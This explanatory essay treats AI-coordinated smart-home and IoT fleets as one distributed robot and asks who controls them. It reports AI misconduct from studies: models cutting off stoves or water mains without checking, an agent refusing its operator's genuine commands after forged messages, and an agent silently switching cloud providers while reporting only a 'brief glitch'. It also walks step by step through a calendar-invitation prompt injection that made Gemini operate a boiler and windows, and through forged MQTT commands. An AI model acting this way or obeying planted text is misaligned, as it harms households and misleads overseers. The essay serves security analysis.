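# Networks of AI-Coordinated Devices as a Distributed Robot, and the Problem of Who Controls Them

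## The idea of a robot spread across many devices

The Internet of Things (IoT) refers to everyday and industrial objects that contain a computer and a network connection, such as thermostats, door locks, cars, streetlights and solar equipment. *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016), argued that these objects and the software that directs them amount to one robot whose body is spread across many devices. *Trusted and Trustworthy AI* (Schneier, 2023) extended the argument to devices directed by large AI models, and concluded that who controls those AIs "matters a lot". The argument rests on an old definition from robotics, and it raises the practical question of who can make many machines act or stop at the same moment, and what happens when that party makes a mistake or loses control of them.

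### The parts of the system in one house

A house might have a smart thermostat, an occupancy sensor in the hall and an electric car charger in the garage. Each is an IoT device. A sensor measures something about the world; the occupancy sensor detects whether anybody is home. An actuator changes something in the world. The charger's actuator is a switch that starts and stops the current to the car, and in other devices it may be a motor, a valve or a lock. The thermostat has both a sensor (a thermometer) and an actuator (a relay that turns on the furnace). The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands for actuators. It can run on a chip inside the thermostat, on a small hub in a cupboard or on a server in another country.

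Suppose all three devices come from one company, send data to its servers, called the vendor cloud, and take commands from them. At six in the evening the sensor detects nobody. The controller, which runs in the vendor cloud, lowers the heating and delays charging the car until midnight, when electricity is cheaper. The company does the same for perhaps 200,000 other houses, and all the devices it commands make up its fleet. From time to time it sends the fleet a firmware update, which is new built-in software that can change anything a device does, including which server it takes commands from. The householder owns the charger, but control, meaning the practical ability to make a device act or stop, lies partly with the company and with anyone who breaks into its servers.

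In many homes, the controller is still a list of rules. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) reports that the average American household had 21 connected devices in 2025, and describes how platforms such as Samsung SmartThings and Apple HomeKit let people link them with trigger-action rules, such as lowering the heating when nobody is home. A newer approach uses an AI agent as the controller. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, so it can turn a vague remark about the cold into commands for specific devices.

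### Schneier's argument and how it changed

The 2016 essay runs in three steps:

1. A robot is something that senses, thinks and acts.
2. The internet now does all three. Phones, cameras and thermostats sense. Processors in the devices and in the cloud interpret the data and work out what to do. Furnaces, vehicles and drones act.
3. The internet is therefore a robot, although its parts lie scattered across the world and few people realize that they are building it.

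Schneier compares the sensors to eyes and ears, the actuators to hands and feet, and the software between them to a brain. He calls the whole system the "World-Sized Web". Much of its processing happens on distant servers, and many of its parts travel with their owners. People can turn off small pieces, but the whole stays on. Even in this first version, he describes a system with no single mind in charge, which may be "more like an organism". He expects corporations and governments to control parts of it, ordinary people to control small parts, and the behavior of the whole to emerge unpredictably from a vast number of small goals.

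The idea had no settled name. The writer Kevin Kelly had called a similar idea "Holos", and Schneier (2018), in *New Book Coming in September*, used "Internet+" as a stopgap and asked readers for a better word. A plainer term is "distributed robot", meaning many devices that sense, decide and act together as one robot.

In his 2017 essay *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, Schneier restates the argument but concedes that the world-size robot has no single body, central brain or single goal, and that different people control different parts of it in different ways. Later, while arguing for a new government agency, he writes that the robot "needs to be viewed as a single entity". These statements are less contradictory than they look, because he means that a weakness in one component can expose components that belong to somebody else. One of his examples is the retailer Target, which intruders entered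 in 2013 with credentials stolen from its heating and ventilation contractor, though neither company wanted to share the other's weaknesses.

The 2023 essay adds AI. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had improved the "thinking" part, and Schneier expected people to start connecting them to sensors and actuators in 2024. His small example is a thermostat that takes account of who is in which room and negotiates with the power company over when to charge the car. His large one is a network of power generation and consumption in which each building is a node, "like an ant colony or a human army". Only the army has a commander, which is the difference that matters most for the question of control. Schneier does not choose between the two comparisons, but his driverless cars fit the army, since he describes them as piloted by a central system in the cloud. Real robotaxis only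 partly match that description.

Schneier writes that if AIs of this kind run everything, it is as though all the executive assistants or lawyers in an industry worked for the same agency. Each assistant serves a different executive and seems independent to that executive. But the agency could read every executive's diary and instruct all the assistants at once, including those working for competitors. So AIs that work in many different places can still all answer to one organization. Schneier adds that an AI that is both trusted and trustworthy will become a critical requirement.

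This conclusion does not follow from the earlier essays. If different people control different parts of the robot, no one controls very much of it. The agency comparison also requires that a few parties run the AIs in a great many places, which the 2023 essay assumes but does not show. Whether they do is an empirical question about each industry, and the answer can differ between thermostats and cars.

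### What roboticists mean by a robot

The definition that Schneier calls classic has roots in early robotics. Shakey, a mobile robot from the late 1960s, perceived its surroundings, planned how to achieve a goal and acted on the plan. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, call this combination revolutionary. By the early 1980s, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most researchers divided a robot's control software into three parts: a sensing system that built a model of the world, a planner that used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system that carried out the plan. Planning took time in this "sense-plan-act" scheme, so the world could change before the plan was ready.

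Rodney Brooks offered an alternative in 1986. His robots had layers of very simple circuits that linked sensors to motors, with no central plan, and they moved around the laboratory much faster than their rivals. So something can be a robot without a central brain. But the design seemed to have limits. The most ambitious of these robots, Herbert, was built to find and fetch soda cans in an office, and Gat knew of no record that it ever did so flawlessly. Later designs put a slow planner back on top of the fast reflexes. Unlike the internet, Herbert also had one body and one job.

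The legal scholar Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, defines a robot as a machine that senses, processes and acts on the world, each to some degree. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act on the world, while a remote-control car with a camera senses and acts but leaves the processing to a person. Calo also imagines a room that projects the image of a person, responds to visitors through sensors and speakers, and can order takeout on its own line of credit. He thinks it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that such a room acts, although for him a robot in the fullest sense still has a physical body and can exert itself physically.

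Engineering standards use a stricter definition. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism" with some autonomy that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning (ISO, 2021). A thermostat and a furnace do none of these in the ordinary sense. A fleet of driverless cars would count as many robots rather than one, and a draft of the same vocabulary has a separate term, "robot cooperation", for exchanges between robots whose motions must work together (ISO, 2025).

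Engineers had thought about robots without a compact body well before Schneier. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *Immobile Robots*, used the word "immobots" for building energy systems, power grids, chemical plants and traffic systems that would use many sensors to model themselves and then reconfigure themselves. The term "Internet of Robotic Things" came later, and *Internet of Robotic Things* (2021) credits it to the analyst Dan Kara. ABI Research's *The Internet of Robotic Things*, which introduced the term, describes devices that combine data from many sources, use local and distributed intelligence to choose a course of action, and then manipulate physical objects. Vermesan, Bröring and colleagues (2017), in *Internet of Robotic Things*, distinguish this from "cloud robotics", where a robot borrows computing power and shared knowledge from remote servers. In their version, many different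 kinds of devices form one architecture, with platforms both in the cloud and near the devices.

Unlike all of these systems, which people intend to build, Schneier's robot comes about by accident, so it is harder to say where it begins and ends.

### Silos, and a test of degree

Buntz (2017), a journalist reporting on a talk Schneier gave that year, objected that the Internet of Things, as a robot, "is more siloed than it is cohesive". It also lacks a central brain and a single goal, as Schneier had already granted. On this view, "robot" is only a metaphor. The objection rests on a logical gap between the second and third steps of the 2016 argument. Some parts of the internet sense, some compute and some act, but it does not follow that the whole does these things as a unit. For example, a baby monitor in Lyon has a sensor and a garage door in Ohio has an actuator, but the monitor's readings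 never move the door.

For the internet as a whole the objection succeeds. It fails for many systems within the internet, and Calo's remark about degrees suggests how to tell them apart. Three questions do most of the work:

- Do the devices share a controller?
- Does sensing in one place drive action in another?
- Is there a joint objective, so that success belongs to the group and one device may do worse for the sake of the rest?

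Four cases show the range. One is a solar fleet, a large number of inverters that one vendor or operator controls. An inverter converts a solar panel's or battery's output into current the grid can use.

| System | Shared controller | Sensing here, action there | Joint objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single smart bulb | No group to share one | No | No |
| A solar fleet | Yes, for settings, updates and shutdown | Usually no; yes if an operator pools the inverters | Usually no; yes if pooled |
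| A robotaxi fleet | Yes for dispatch and updates; each car steers itself | Partly, for example when one car's report of a closed road reroutes others | Yes, to serve riders across a city |
| The whole internet | No | In patches | No |

The bulb is just a lamp with a radio in it. The robotaxi fleet comes closest to a distributed robot, even though each car is also a robot. The solar fleet is harder to classify. On most days each inverter responds to conditions at its own grid connection and exports whatever its panels produce, so the fleet looks like thousands of separate appliances. It becomes more like a robot when an operator starts to treat the inverters as one power station, which may require only new software.

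Separate device systems can be connected in the same way inside a house. In *HearthNet* (Haddadi, 2026), AI agents on a single home hub control many different kinds of devices.

### Why shared control matters more than the word

*The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) argues that people define a technology according to what they need the definition for. An engineer designing a gripper has good reason to require a moving mechanism. For security, the relevant feature is a shared controller, because it determines how much one party or one fault can set in motion. Herbert was a robot by almost any standard, but it could do little harm beyond an office. An unpooled solar fleet barely resembles a robot, yet a single disconnect command could reach every inverter in it, even with no joint objective and no exchange of readings between roofs.

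On October 21, 2016, as Schneier recounts, someone took over a large number of insecure webcams, video recorders and routers and used them to flood Dyn with traffic. Dyn provided a critical service to many large websites, and Twitter, Reddit and Netflix went offline. The devices had unrelated owners and uses, and were about as siloed as devices can be, but the attacker gave them a shared controller and a joint objective. The attack involved no AI and moved no actuators, so it is evidence about remote control, not about robots. It still considerably weakens the objection from silos, because the people who ordinarily run the devices may not be the only ones who could.

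Actuators make crashes and intrusions more dangerous. Schneier contrasts a computer crash that loses a spreadsheet with a pacemaker crash that kills its wearer. When an intruder reaches heating, vehicles or medical devices, the damage is physical and a backup does not undo it.

The other two questions in the test remain useful because they concern failures that can happen without an intruder. When a sensor in one place triggers action in another, a false reading can do harm even if nobody gives a bad order. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this in simulation. It put one AI model in command of a mobile robot and the house's networked devices, including cameras, smoke and leak sensors, the stove and the water main. The same smoke alarm could mean a pan about to ignite, a pan already on fire, somebody cooking or a faulty sensor, and each called for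 a different response. Delay was also dangerous, since in one task the pan caught fire 170 seconds after the alarm.

The best of six models scored 61.9% overall. Across all six, failures that involved a forbidden intervention were more than twice as common as failures to make a required one. Three of the models shut off the stove or the water main before looking at a single image, even when nothing was wrong. ElMallah and colleagues tested one simulated house at a time, so the results don't show how often such errors would occur in real homes. The authorized controller made these errors while doing its ordinary job, with no attacker present. In one house, such an error spoils a dinner or cuts off the water. If one vendor ran the same model in 200,000 houses, a fault in the alarm software could produce the same mistake in many of them at once.

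## How sensors, AI models and machines are joined into one system

Alarm software is only one of the programs between a sensor's reading and a device's response. Home Assistant, a free program that people run on their own hardware to control a smart home, has public code and documentation, so a reader can trace a command through such a series of programs.

### One command from start to finish

Suppose a family runs Home Assistant on a small computer and has asked an AI agent to light the hall when people come home after dark. At 9:40 p.m., somebody opens the front door, and a motion sensor in the hall sends a short message with its name, the time and the reading.

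The message goes to a broker, a server that passes messages between devices and controllers. Many home systems use a protocol called MQTT for this. Each message has a topic, such as "hall/motion", and the broker forwards it to every program that has subscribed to that topic. The sensor doesn't need a list of recipients, so the family can add a lamp or a second controller without changing the sensor. For the same reason, any program with access to the broker can read and send messages, unless the owner has set rules about who may use which topics.

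The agent is one of the subscribers. Its software combines the new reading, the state of the other devices, the family's instructions and a list of tools into a text for the model. Tools are functions that the model can request by name. The model responds with a tool call, which here might request the "turn on" tool with "hall lamp" as the argument. The model only writes this request, and ordinary software carries it out.

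First, though, the software checks the request. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, each tool has a schema that defines the arguments it accepts. If the tool fails, the model receives an error message and can try again, for up to ten rounds in the sample code. The built-in tools for controlling devices can reach only devices the owner has exposed to the assistant, so a family can choose not to expose the front-door lock.

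A schema will reject an invalid command, such as setting brightness to "purple", but it will accept a valid one that may be harmful, such as turning off the heating in January. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) describe the same weakness in a ground robot that takes its plans from a cloud model. They mapped how data would flow through the robot and found no independent check on the meaning of an instruction at any point between the user's words and the motors. They analyzed a design and did not attack a working robot.

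If the request passes, Home Assistant sends the command to the lamp. The lamp turns on and confirms this by reporting its new state. Home Assistant then logs the time, the command and, ideally, the agent that gave it. Commercial systems keep logs too. The Activity tab in Google's Home app collects events from all connected devices in a single history.

### Three places to make the decision

The model in this example could run on a distant server or on the computer in the cupboard. The choice affects where the family's data goes, where someone could stop a bad command and what still works during an internet outage.

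| Where the deciding happens | Where household data goes | Where someone can check commands | What an internet outage does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cloud | To the vendor's servers | At one central point | Stops the assistant; wall switches and rules stored in the home still work |
| On local machines | Nowhere outside the home | On each machine separately | Very little, as long as the home network works |
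| A mixture | To the cloud for some requests only | In both places | Stops the cloud model; simple commands still work |

The big commercial assistants do most of their decision-making in the cloud. Google says that Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant, requires an internet connection. Amazon's Alexa+ uses large language models on Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon says it passes tasks to "experts", groups of instructions and software connections for particular jobs. This gives the vendor one place to check and record every command, but an intruder who gets in there can also reach every home.

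Home Assistant documents how to connect a local model, which runs on the owner's machine. The default is a small version of Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. By default, it can take in 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, and the list of devices exposed to the model has to fit within that limit. A home computer may also be too weak to run a second model that checks the first.

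Many Home Assistant users combine an AI model with an older assistant that has a fixed list of commands. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains that the older assistant answers first and passes on only what it can't understand. For example, it handles "Turn on the kitchen light" itself but may pass a remark that the kitchen is dark to the model. Simple commands are therefore faster and don't depend on an outside company. If the model is Claude, which runs on servers outside the home, the agent appears as unavailable when the connection breaks, according to Home Assistant's *Anthropic* documentation.

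The owner can also let an outside AI app such as ChatGPT or Claude operate the home. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* documentation, named after a standard for connecting models to tools, a new connection by default offers all sets of tools, including one that can perform any action in the system. It requires an administrator's account. The owner can limit the app to tools that change nothing, but this option is off by default. Claude asks for permission before using a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow it.

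### Measurements from a working home

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, measured how such a chain performs and what happens when someone abuses it. Their test system was one that they also used every day for home automation. Three machines ran agents through OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and each agent used a different company's model:

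- A Mac mini ran the coordinating agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the MQTT broker.
- A Motorola phone ran a mobile agent based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- A small Intel computer ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and linked the others to Home Assistant.

The three machines had 13 devices between them: five lights, three switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. An encrypted private network connected the machines, and the broker could not be reached from the public internet.

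The researchers call this arrangement local, but only the messages between agents and devices stayed on the private network. The models ran on their makers' servers, so the arrangement was a mixture by the definitions in the table above.

#### Speed

The researchers timed 150 commands that switched a light. Home Assistant confirmed the new state an average of 117 milliseconds (ms) after the agent published its command, and within 152 ms for 95% of the commands.

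| Stage | Mean delay |
|---|---|
| The agent publishes the command to the broker | 36.4 ms |
| Home Assistant reads the light's current state | 28.6 ms |
| Home Assistant sends the command to the light | 27.6 ms |
| Home Assistant confirms the new state | 24.1 ms |
| Total | 116.7 ms |

The total delay in the table excludes the time the model needs to decide, which can be much longer. Google (2026) announced in April that it had made some Gemini for Home commands up to 1.5 seconds faster, a saving more than ten times that total.

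A monitoring program that saw the record of a bad command after 117 ms could still stop a slow device. A door lock takes roughly 500 ms to turn, so the program would have nearly 400 ms left to stop it, and a motorized valve takes one or two seconds. The program would be too late to stop a solid-state relay, an electronic switch with no moving parts, which acts in under 5 ms. No person could react in time to stop either the lock or the relay. Zhan and colleagues timed lights rather than locks. They showed that there is time for a monitor, but did not build one to test whether it would work.

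They later added two machines and measured how the delay grows with the number of agents. Sending a command to one agent took 35 ms, and sending it to four in turn took 55 ms. Broadcasting it to all four at once also took 35 ms, because the broker copies the command for each agent. The test covered only four agents, but it illustrates why a shared broker makes it easy to command many machines at once.

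#### Forged commands

In normal use, the records were excellent. The researchers checked 100 commands, and every one carried its sender, time, type and identification number. But each sender filled in these details itself, and nothing verified them. The researchers then tried four kinds of forgery:

- a command with no sender;
- a command with another agent's name on it;
- an old command sent again;
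- a command published directly to a safety-critical topic, bypassing the agents.

The broker accepted all four, as designed. MQTT delivers messages, and the people who set up the system are responsible for adding further protection, such as signed commands. The forger first needed access to the private network and the broker, which a stolen phone or a malicious add-on for one of the agents could provide.

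The forgeries also had the unplanned effect of making the coordinating agent treat all MQTT messages as suspect. It refused genuine commands from its operator, who had to confirm them through the messaging app Telegram. An attacker might therefore be able to lock the owner out even if the agent carries out none of the forged commands. A conventional program would not have reacted to the content of the messages in this way.

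The agents also lost track of one another's work when no one was attacking them. They copied whole task descriptions into their messages, and within minutes the copies no longer matched. One agent took part in an experiment over MQTT while its Telegram session had no record of it. A shared file history that records who made each change and shows conflicts addressed the problem.

#### A silent switch to another company

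Next, the researchers sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its model could handle. OpenClaw switched to a model on Anthropic's servers without notifying anyone. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch", and the MQTT traffic looked normal. The researchers noticed the switch because they were recording network traffic, which showed ten lookups of Anthropic's address where there had been none.

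The household's data probably moved from one cloud company to another. The paper presents this as data leaving the home when a local model fails, but it also describes the phone as using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the model calls as going to cloud providers. The move is still a serious problem for an owner who had agreed to only one of the companies.

The paper's figures on data leaving the home also need careful interpretation. During a ten-minute session with 280 operations, the Intel computer sent nothing outside the private network, while ten calls to OpenAI's servers sent about 65,000 bytes. The researchers acknowledge that the two workloads differed. The Intel computer's agent also relied on a cloud model, so it presumably made no decisions during the session with no outside traffic.

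#### A gap of 35.7 seconds

Finally, the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi and made it reconnect through a USB cable. For 35.7 seconds, the phone could not receive commands or send log entries. If the agent had unlocked a door just before the connection failed, the record would have arrived more than half a minute late. Almost all the delay came from the network, since reconnecting to the broker took only 9.3 ms on average in a separate test.

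The researchers treat 35.7 seconds as an upper bound because a USB cable is a developer's tool, and most phones would switch to a mobile network instead, probably faster. Some gap is likely in any system whose agents move between networks, and an attacker who can jam the Wi-Fi can choose when it happens.

### Does architecture matter more than the model?

Zhan and colleagues conclude from these results that the arrangement of a system determines its security more than any protection in the model or its prompt, but their experiments can't show this. They excluded prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, from their threat model. They also never compared the same attack with and without protection in the model, so they didn't measure how much that protection helps.

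Their main argument is that a cloud agent with the best available protections still sends household data to outside servers, while a local agent with no protections sends none. This is correct, and no improvement to the model would change it. But the comparison is about privacy and doesn't show which agent is more likely to unlock the door for a stranger. If someone tricks the model into sending a bad command, even a perfect network will deliver it, with the correct sender and a complete log entry. The network will also deliver commands that the model sends by mistake, such as the premature shutoffs that ElMallah and colleagues found.

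A fair test would run the same attacks against cloud, local and mixed versions of one home, each with and without protections in the model. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the arrangement determines where data goes, who can forge a command and where a check could be added, while the model determines which commands the system issues. Zhan and colleagues come close to this position elsewhere in the paper, calling for defenses in both the infrastructure and the agent and writing that "neither alone is sufficient".

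### How far AI models control devices in late 2026

Schneier's forecast for 2024 was right about the year, at least for hobbyists. In May 2024, Home Assistant (2024) announced that language models could now control devices through its software.

Mass-market products came later. Amazon launched Alexa+ in the United States in 2025, as IoT Insider reports. Google (2025) introduced Gemini for Home that October, and by late May 2026 most existing users in 19 countries could opt in. According to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026), Google will retire the older assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027, and Gemini will then be the only way to talk to Google on them.

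The number of devices these models control is harder to establish. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says there are over 600 million Alexa devices, and Amazon says 97% of the devices it has shipped can support Alexa+ (Gülen, 2026). In October, Amazon (2026) claimed that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using the new Alexa. For Google's home system, iAfrica reported a company figure of more than 800 million connected devices, but an undated Google developer page gives more than 250 million. The Open Home Foundation (2026), the nonprofit behind Home Assistant, counts more than 2 million active installations.

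| System | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Over 600 million devices | Products with Alexa in them, not the lamps and locks they control |
| New Alexa | "Hundreds of millions" of customers | People who use it for any purpose, including music and questions |
| Google Home | Over 250 million or over 800 million devices | Devices connected to Google's system, whether or not Gemini commands them |
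| Home Assistant | Over 2 million installations | Homes that run the program, with or without an AI model |

These figures show how many devices an AI model could reach, or how many people could use such a model, not how many devices one actually controls. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) does list smart home control among the common requests to the new assistant.

At a press event in October 2026, an Amazon executive said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart home actions in Japan in a year, according to the Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). That is about 7 million a day. Amazon announced the Japanese launch of Alexa+ at the same event, so the older assistant had carried out almost all of these actions. People had given a central service control of their lights and air conditioners before it used a large model.

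In most of the uses that the makers describe, the model translates a person's request into a device command. When somebody asks for the living room to be "a little warmer", Gemini turns the request into a thermostat setting. A feature that Google released in May 2026 also lets the model determine when devices act. The user still chooses what the devices do, and describes the event that should trigger them, such as a raccoon near the trash bin. Gemini monitors the camera and starts the automation when it recognizes the event. In this setup, a large model connects sensing in one place to action in another.

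Schneier also expected the thermostat to negotiate with the power company. Google's release notes from late April to early June 2026 describe faster commands, better schedules and camera triggers, but no such negotiation. Companies that pool home batteries and car chargers do decide when charging happens, often across thousands of homes. Their software typically forecasts prices and demand and calculates the cheapest schedule, which doesn't require a language model. These fleets are closer to Schneier's network of buildings than any voice assistant is, because the devices work toward a joint objective, but they are weaker evidence for his prediction about large AI models.

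The home assistants share a controller but have no joint objective, since each household gives its own orders. The controller is becoming more widely shared, because Google offers other manufacturers ready-made designs for cameras and speakers with Gemini built in (*What's new*, 2026), so devices from different brands can depend on the same model. When Google moved Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1 in May 2026, it changed how spoken commands are interpreted in homes in many countries without changing the lamps and locks in them.

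## Who can give the devices orders

The owner of a car charger may sell it, lend it or throw it away, but anyone with the right password, server or secret key can send it commands. The charger carries out any valid command in the same way, no matter who sent it.

Owners can usually cut a device's electricity, and nobody can prevent this remotely. But it helps only if they know something is wrong, and they lose the use of the device.

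### Seven routes to a device

The table describes a typical system. Particular vendors differ, sometimes a lot.

| Route | What someone must hold | Devices within reach | How misuse would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's account | A password, or the login token stored in the app | One household's, if the vendor checks permissions | Odd entries in the home's activity log |
| The vendor cloud | A staff login, or access to the servers that send commands | The whole fleet | Many devices acting together; entries in logs that owners can't see |
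| Firmware updates | The update server and the vendor's signing key | Every device that accepts the update | Perhaps not at all, since altered software can report normal readings |
| Installers and other third parties | An installer's login, or permission that owners gave to another app | Every customer of that installer or app | Commands logged under a legitimate partner's name |
| The company hosting the servers | Administrator access to the machines it rents out | Every fleet run from those machines | An outage shows at once; copying or tampering may not |
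| A state with legal power over the vendor | Authority to compel the company or its staff | Every fleet of every vendor it can compel | As a routine command or update, which the vendor may have to keep secret |
| Anyone whose text or images the AI reads | A way to put words in front of the model, such as an email address | Whatever the AI can operate for that user | As a genuine command from the owner's own assistant |

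The owner's account gives control over the fewest devices and takes the least skill to use. A former partner who still has the password can turn off the heating from another city.

In the vendor cloud, one login may be enough to command the whole fleet. Careful vendors protect firmware better by signing each update with a secret key. The device checks the signature before installing the update, so an attacker who breaks into the update server can't install altered software without the key. An attacker who also has the key could install software that blocks all later updates, and the vendor would then have to repair or replace the devices one by one. The altered software could also send false readings, which the owner could detect only with an independent instrument, such as the electricity meter.

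Installers often keep remote access to every system they have fitted so they can fix faults without a visit. Intruders got into Target's network using the credentials of a heating contractor that had similar standing access. Owners also grant access when they let an energy company or a scheduling app operate their devices. The consultancy DNV has rated the risk of several of these forms of access for solar inverters.

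Many vendors rent their servers from a hosting company, which can stop a fleet's communications by switching those servers off. To command the devices, the company would also need the vendor's keys or a way to alter the vendor's software. How hard that is depends mostly on where the vendor keeps the keys.

A government can order the vendor's engineers to control the devices, so it doesn't need to break in. A government with authority over the company can do this wherever the devices are, so it may be able to affect thermostats in countries where it has no other authority.

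The ways of giving orders described so far require a credential or some authority over a person who has one. People can also give the devices orders without either, by writing text that an AI model will read. The company that supplies the model may be able to give orders too, which matters most when many vendors use the same supplier.

### One token and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

An owner's account is limited to one household's devices only if the vendor's servers enforce that limit. In February 2026, news reports described a fleet whose servers did not enforce it.

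Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his Romo, the first robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers. He then wrote his own app, which connected with the token that proved he owned his vacuum. Roughly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed*, which broke the story.

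DJI's servers used an MQTT message broker, like the home systems described earlier. DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to this broker, which did not limit access by topic. Any logged-in user could subscribe to a wildcard, a pattern that matches many topics at once, and receive messages from other people's machines. Authentication establishes who a user is, while authorization establishes what that user may do. Azdoufal's token was genuine, so authentication worked, but the servers did not check whether it authorized him to access other people's vacuums.

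The open functions included:

- live video from the vacuums' cameras;
- sound from their microphones;
- floor plans that the vacuums had made of people's homes;
- status data, such as battery level and the room being cleaned;
- remote control of the vacuum's movements.

The evidence is stronger for the maps and status data, which a journalist at The Verge helped check, than for remote control. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* recounts that Azdoufal found the journalist's vacuum from its 14-digit serial number, saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and produced an accurate map of the home from another country. The evidence for remote control is Azdoufal's own account to The Verge that he could steer the machines and had tried his access out with a friend. A broker with no topic limits would presumably accept commands as readily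 as it sent data, but a trial with one friend is weak evidence about steering 7,000 machines at once.

Accounts of DJI's response differ. The company says it found a permission error itself in late January and fixed it on its servers in early February, according to Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that The Verge told DJI about the flaw after Azdoufal shared his findings. DJI had not fully fixed the flaw and was still working on patches when TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* appeared. DJI later told Popular Science that it had "resolved" the issue.

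The main fault was in DJI's cloud servers, and fixing it there was quickest because the vacuums themselves did not need to be changed. The servers were also the best place to detect misuse, since anyone checking for it could easily notice one token drawing data from thousands of machines. Owners had no comparable data to check.

No AI model directed the vacuums, so this is a case of remote control. But an AI coding assistant did much of the decoding of DJI's system for a man who wanted to play with his vacuum.

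### A calendar invitation that turned on a boiler

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used no token for anyone's home. They needed only the target's email address and a way to share something, such as a calendar invitation. Their targets were Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, and they attacked only their own accounts. The attack is a form of prompt injection, and it ran as follows:

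1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions meant for the model.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini retrieves the titles, including the planted one.
3. The planted instructions require Gemini to wait for the user's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you.
4. The user replies, and Gemini operates the boiler, the lights or the windows through Google Home.

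The delay got around a protection that Google had built into Gemini, which consisted of a coordinating model and several specialized agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. Only the coordinator could start an agent, and each agent's working text stayed private, but the coordinator read each agent's output. The calendar agent could therefore pass along the title without starting the home agent itself, and the coordinator acted on the title one turn later.

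The researchers analyzed 14 scenarios in five classes and rated the risk of each.

| Class | What the planted text causes | Scenarios, with rated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Altered answers within one conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | A false entry in the assistant's lasting memory | Disinformation (low) |
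| Tool misuse | Misuse of the tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Use of a different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Use of another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a worm that spreads by email (critical) |

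The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk, but its list puts 10 of 14, or 71%, in that range. The difference may come from video streaming, which the researchers carried out in two ways; counting it twice gives 11 of 15, or 73%. The paper also supports some scenarios better than others. For disinformation, it relies on an earlier blog post, and it describes the worm as something attackers could build from the email theft.

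#### How the ratings work

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four scores, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The researchers rated the windows scenario critical because someone could photograph the user at home through the opening. They rated the danger of burglary one step lower, as severe.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Most scenarios scored 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for required knowledge (an email address), 3 for preparation time and 2 for the user's part in it:

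(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Scores of 2.4 or higher count as "very likely". They are judgments about effort, not measured success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which reanalyzes the attack, notes that the planted text can work only when the user asks about the calendar, and may fail even then. It also found no way for the attacker to send further orders in the version it examined. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from people they know, which blocks invitations from strangers but not from a former partner.

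#### The lower rating after countermeasures

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, about six months before they published. Google responded by adding more confirmation prompts before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that try to detect injected instructions. It says it validated these measures through internal testing. In its statement in the paper, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on the live product.

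The paper also has a second, much lower set of ratings: six scenarios at medium, four at low and four at very low. People could easily take these for a retest of Gemini after Google's repairs. They are the researchers' estimate of what would happen if an assistant had a combination of protections that they propose, which overlaps with Google's. One of these would stop the assistant from starting another agent after it has read outside material, unless the user confirms. The researchers assume that an attacker would then need deep AI expertise, a cluster of processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation:

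(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

The estimated score is very close to 1.2, the boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". If a laptop user with ordinary programming skills could still manage the attack, or if preparation took weeks instead of months, the score would cross that boundary and the windows scenario's rating would go from medium back to high. Nassi and colleagues may well be right that the protections help a great deal, but nobody attacked an assistant that had them.

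### Why planted text can become a command

When the hall sensor in the earlier example reports motion, its message has separate fields for the sensor's name and the reading. The program that receives the message treats anything in the reading field as a reading, because its programmer fixed that rule in advance.

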